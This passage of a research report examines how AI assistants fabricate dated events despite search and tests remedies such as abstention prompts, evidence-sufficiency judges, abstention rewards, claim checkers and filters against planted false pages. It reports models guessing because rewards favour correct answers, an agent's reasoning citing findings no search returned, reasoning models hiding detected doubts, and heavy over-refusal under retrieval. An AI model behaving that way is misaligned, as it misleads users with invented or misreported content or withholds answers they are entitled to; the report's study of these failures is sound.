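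Copilot's vaccine trial is better documented than any of these, since the 2006 page shows where the error came from, but Copilot placed a real event at the wrong time. None of the cases has all three things needed for a clear example of invention despite search: a record of the search, a dated event that never happened, and a check that none of the retrieved pages had reported it.

### Working out frequency and cause

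Cases become public when someone notices them and thinks them worth reporting, so reported cases favour errors about wars, famous people and the Holocaust. A false date for a local strike could mislead a reader for years without anyone checking it. Checking is slow even for professional journalists, and the EBU's participants said a single answer could take several hours.

Audits can report a failure rate because they ask a known number of questions, but auditors choose those questions. A Google spokesperson told NPR that the outlet's queries were rare and not representative of normal use. This is probably right, and it limits what the failure rate can show. Estimating how often users receive a fabricated event in reply to a false premise requires multiplying the rate at which assistants accept such premises by the share of users' questions that contain them. The audits measure only the acceptance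 rate, and mainly for well-known falsehoods.

An audit could find no fabricated events even if assistants repeat many of them. Suppose one question in 1,000 names an event that never happened, and assistants accept the event as real a quarter of the time. Then one answer in 4,000 would repeat a fabricated event from the question, and an audit of 3,000 ordinary answers might easily find none. OpenAI told CJR in early 2025 that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users. If each asked one question a week, there would be 100,000 such answers a week. Both rates are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out events that assistants add on their own.

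Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR, far fewer than the third in Oumi's audit. Only a small fraction of those unsupported cases contained fabricated claims, and the rest lacked citations. Fabrication therefore seems much rarer than missing support. The study offers the most useful figure for events that assistants add on their own, but it covered claims in general, not dated events.

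Finding the cause is harder still, because outsiders can't see everything an assistant read. The Stanford researchers could sort errors by cause because each question came from a known BBC article, which they could compare with the answer, but an invented event has no such article. Companies may also change their products in response to an audit. Microsoft's search engine no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries that NPR passed on, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

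## Trials of remedies

Developers can try to reduce fabrication by changing the instructions, the search tool or the model's training, or by checking the draft answer before the user sees it. A trial has to count both the false answers a remedy prevents and the good answers it loses, because an assistant that declined every question would never invent an event. Hardly any trials tested remedies on invented events with dates, and the closest one gave the models no search tool.

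### Instructions, examples and added documents

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tried four remedies that need no retraining. They used six models and the same answerable and unanswerable questions as in their over-searching tests.

| Average of six models | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Examples | 69.6% | 63.4% |
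| Self-evaluation | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Added negative documents | 70.9% | 53.8% |

The prompt permitted the model to abstain. It said that the question might be unanswerable and that, if so, the model should briefly explain the problem and reply "I don't know". This raised abstention by ten points, lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and cut the computation used per correct response by about a quarter.

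The next prompt added five examples. Three were unanswerable questions: who will be US president in 2050, what the capital of the moon is, and what the weather is like. These match the three kinds of unanswerable question in the test, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds. The Dock Hill question looks more like one of the answerable examples, which asks who was president in 2010.

For self-evaluation, the model first classified the question as one to answer or decline. The prompt's instructions were to decline questions with false premises and answer those about "documented historical events". These instructions help little with the Dock Hill strike, because following them requires already knowing whether anyone had documented it.

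Some of the improvement may come from the wording of the replies. Two of the prompts asked for the exact words "I don't know", which an automatic judge can easily recognise as an abstention.

The averages also combine very different results from individual models. With examples in the prompt, Kimi K2's abstention rate rose 17 points and its accuracy fell only 0.3, while GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate rose 19.5 points and its accuracy fell 4.2. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.5 points of accuracy when given permission to abstain, but self-evaluation increased its abstention by nearly as much with no loss of accuracy. A developer would have to test the prompts on its own model.

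The added documents were meant to supply the negative evidence that search rarely finds. For every question, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten short encyclopedia-style texts on why the information was unavailable, citing reasons such as privacy law or missing historical records. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues suggest that these texts helped least because they ranked poorly in searches and ordinary pages outnumbered them. The instruction not to quote any part of the question probably lowered their ranking, and each search returned only three passages. The researchers also added such texts for the answerable questions, where they were wrong, yet accuracy fell by only half a point, which also suggests that the texts seldom reached the models.

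The main problem with this remedy is that somebody would have to write about Dock Hill before a user asked about it, and better ranking wouldn't solve that.

### Answering only when the search has found enough

In selective answering, a detector estimates whether the retrieved passages are sufficient, and the assistant declines to answer if the estimate is below a threshold. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such systems by their coverage (the share of cases they accept) and their error rate on those cases. A stricter threshold should reduce errors, but it also reduces coverage.

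Chandradevan and colleagues first tested the ideal case, a detector that is always right. They deleted the answers to 557 real questions from a Wikipedia index. When a model searched for one of these answers, the search tool returned only a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information.

This raised average abstention across Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 24% to 84% and cut wrong answers from 65% to 11%. A warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages had almost no effect, so the passages themselves seem to make the models more likely to answer.

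Other models ignored the message. Search-R1, a small research agent whose training rewarded only correct answers, abstained on less than 1% of the questions. In 72% of its wrong answers after such messages, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models in the trial, abstained on 3.2% of the questions with the tool's message and 1.4% without it. They answered about 39% correctly from memory and 43% wrongly. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better than the message. It raised their abstention rate to 17.3%, and their accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly.

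A real search tool has to work out for itself that it has failed. Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors, two of which show the range when paired with Qwen3-8B:

- A simple detector used only the search engine's relevance scores. It wrongly rejected searches on 5–7% of answerable questions, but it caught a failure on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other.
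- A strict language-model judge read the passages and caught 61% and 71%. It also rejected at least one search on roughly a third of the answerable questions.

With the strict judge, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 15% to 54% in one set and from 12% to 57% in the other. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by about one percentage point, probably because it could search again and would have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway. Haiku, which answered more questions correctly without the judge, lost more accuracy. On the harder set, the judge rejected at least one search for 52% of Haiku's answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 54% to 45%.

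### Training models to abstain, or not to

Much recent training has made models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models without search on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced correct abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science, where it improved accuracy.

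The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable without stating this in their output.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on sample answers and preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstention. Because this compares the same model before and after the reward, it is more direct evidence that rewards encourage guessing than a list of benchmarks.

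*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 4 Argon had a low guessing rate at a high effort setting, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't have to make a model guess.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent with a reward for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. The basic reward for abstaining was

r = 1 − p^γ,

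where p is how often an earlier version of the model had answered that question correctly, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call "courage". If the model's chance of success is still p, abstaining pays more on average when p is below about 0.25 for γ = 0.2, or below 0.5 for γ = 1. During training, the reward also fell when the model abstained too often and rose when it abstained too rarely.

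The best result came from Qwen2.5-7B with γ = 0.2, after the model had learned to search from examples.

| Per 1,000 questions | Trained without a reward for abstaining | Trained with the adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 552 | 529 |
| Wrong | 436 | 279 |
| Declined | 12 | 192 |

The agent therefore gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer correct ones, which is worthwhile for most purposes. The adjustment seems to matter, because a model trained from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining declined 99.9% of the questions. A model that is still bad at searching can get a small, certain reward by always abstaining.

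The improvement may not carry over to other conditions. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested the released version of this agent, with its original prompt, on questions whose evidence the team had deleted, and recorded no abstentions. This result is hard to reconcile with the 19% in the original tests, although the questions differed and the two teams may also have recognised abstentions differently.

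Yang and colleagues trained their own agent on versions of Wikipedia they had altered, with a penalty of 0.1 for wrong answers. Some versions lacked the page with the answer, and others contained several paraphrased copies of a false claim.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Declined when the evidence was missing |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.2% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 1.4% |
| *EchoSpec* training | 37.6% |

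The *EchoSpec* agent also declined 27.8% of the questions whose evidence was intact, so most of its abstentions can't be a response to missing evidence. MADAM-RAG, a system in which models debate the retrieved documents, had the same problem to a greater degree. It declined 84% of the questions with missing evidence, but also 76% of those with intact evidence.

### Training on events that never happened

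In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) came closest to training models on invented events. They mainly wanted to teach models new facts, so they invented typhoons, elections and tournaments dated 2030 to 2035. They trained three small models on articles and questions about 29 of these events.

The training used pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. For events in the articles, a correct answer was preferred to an abstention. For unknown events, or details too specific for anyone to know, an abstention was preferred to an invented answer. The researchers then asked 258 new questions that called for abstention.

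| Correct abstention | Before training | Invented events only | Invented events and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

With the full mixture, Llama declined six more questions than before, Gemma declined 21 more, and OLMo declined 29 fewer. The results may be mixed because the training discouraged abstention on some invented events and encouraged it on others. A developer who wanted only abstention could leave out the part that discouraged it, but this trial doesn't show how well that would work.

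The questions were also easier than the Dock Hill one because many asked about the 2030s or later, and a future date is itself a reason to abstain.

Retrieval led to severe over-refusal in the same study. Llama 3.1 8B, without the new training, used several existing methods to look up the invented facts. Averaged across these methods, it declined 72.5% of answerable questions and answered only 17% correctly. The methods often failed to find the right facts, but Zheng and colleagues report that the model also declined when the facts were present. When the facts were placed directly in the prompt, the same model answered 63% correctly.

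### Checking the draft

A claim checker compares each claim in a draft with the retrieved passages, much as the citation audits did, but before the user sees the answer. The assistant can then delete unsupported claims, search again or decline to answer. The checker has to test the whole claim, including the connection between the date and the name. The small checkers that Abbas and colleagues tested often missed even a conflicting number.

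Other detectors use signals from inside the model. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace how much each earlier piece of text contributed to each piece of the answer. They observed that unsupported pieces drew more on the answer's own earlier text and less on the retrieved passages. A small language model compares each piece of the answer with the text that contributed most to it, and the detector fails the whole answer if the share of suspect pieces exceeds a threshold.

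This method did better overall than earlier detectors on two data sets, one containing answers from Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so an outside developer couldn't use it on a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The threshold for rejecting an answer can cause over-refusal by itself. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of sound statements, independently of one another. If one flag is enough to reject an answer, the detector will reject 40% of sound ten-statement answers. Requiring two flags lowers this to 9%, but a history of a mining town with nine true statements and one invented strike can then pass even when the detector flags the strike. Removing only the flagged statements would avoid this trade-off.

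The next table shows which of the four routes to a fabricated event each remedy could catch. Its entries are based on how the remedies work, because no trial has compared them on all four routes.

| | Event named by the user | Event added by the assistant | False page | Merged or redated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or training to abstain | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
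| Check for sufficient passages | Yes | No | No | If it rejects near matches |
| Claim checker | Yes | Yes | No | If it tests the whole claim |
| Internal-signal detector | If the details came from memory | If it came from memory | No | Probably not |

A check of whether the retrieved passages are sufficient misses events that the assistant adds, because the passages may be adequate for the user's question. A detector based on the model's internal signals is weak on merged events, because the borrowed date did come from a retrieved page and so its origin looks sound.

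A false page defeats all three checks, because it makes the passages sufficient, supports the claim and really is the model's source.

Yang and colleagues tested filters and training against false pages when a true page was also available. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 59% of its correct answers when given eight copies of a false claim. A filter called TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones, reduced this to 23%. Against a single false page, it only reduced the rate from 42% to 35%, so one spoof article might well get through. *EchoSpec* training lowered the rate to 29% with eight copies and 14% with one, partly by teaching the agent to keep searching until it reached the true page, but no such page exists for an invented strike.

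### Choosing between two settings

A developer can weigh these gains against the losses by setting a penalty k for each false answer, as in the scoring rule described earlier. Suppose 1,000 users each ask about one event, and 100 of the events are invented. The developer can leave the prompt unchanged or add the examples that Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested.

This comparison assumes that the average rates for unanswerable questions apply to the invented events, and those for answerable questions to the real ones. It also assumes that every correct answer lost by adding the examples becomes an abstention. Wrong answers about real events are then equally common with and without the examples, so the comparison can leave them out.

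| Per 1,000 questions | No remedy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about real events | 642.6 | 626.4 |
| False answers about invented events | 49.8 | 36.6 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | 592.8 | 589.8 |
| Points with a penalty of 4 | 443.4 | 480.0 |

The examples prevent about 13 false answers but lose about 16 correct ones, so they are better than no remedy only when the penalty for a false answer is above about 1.2. At a penalty of 1, no remedy is slightly better, while at 4 the examples are clearly better.

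Whether the examples are worth adding also depends on the share of questions that concern invented events. That share must exceed about 3% with a penalty of 4, and 12% with a penalty of 1.

The result depends on the assumption that the 16 lost answers became abstentions. This fits the suspicion of Xie, Gopinath and colleagues that examples make models abstain too readily. If the lost answers became wrong answers instead, using no remedy would be the better choice under both penalties. If the examples also turned some existing wrong answers into abstentions, the examples would do better than they do in the table. A developer would need to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for real events before choosing.
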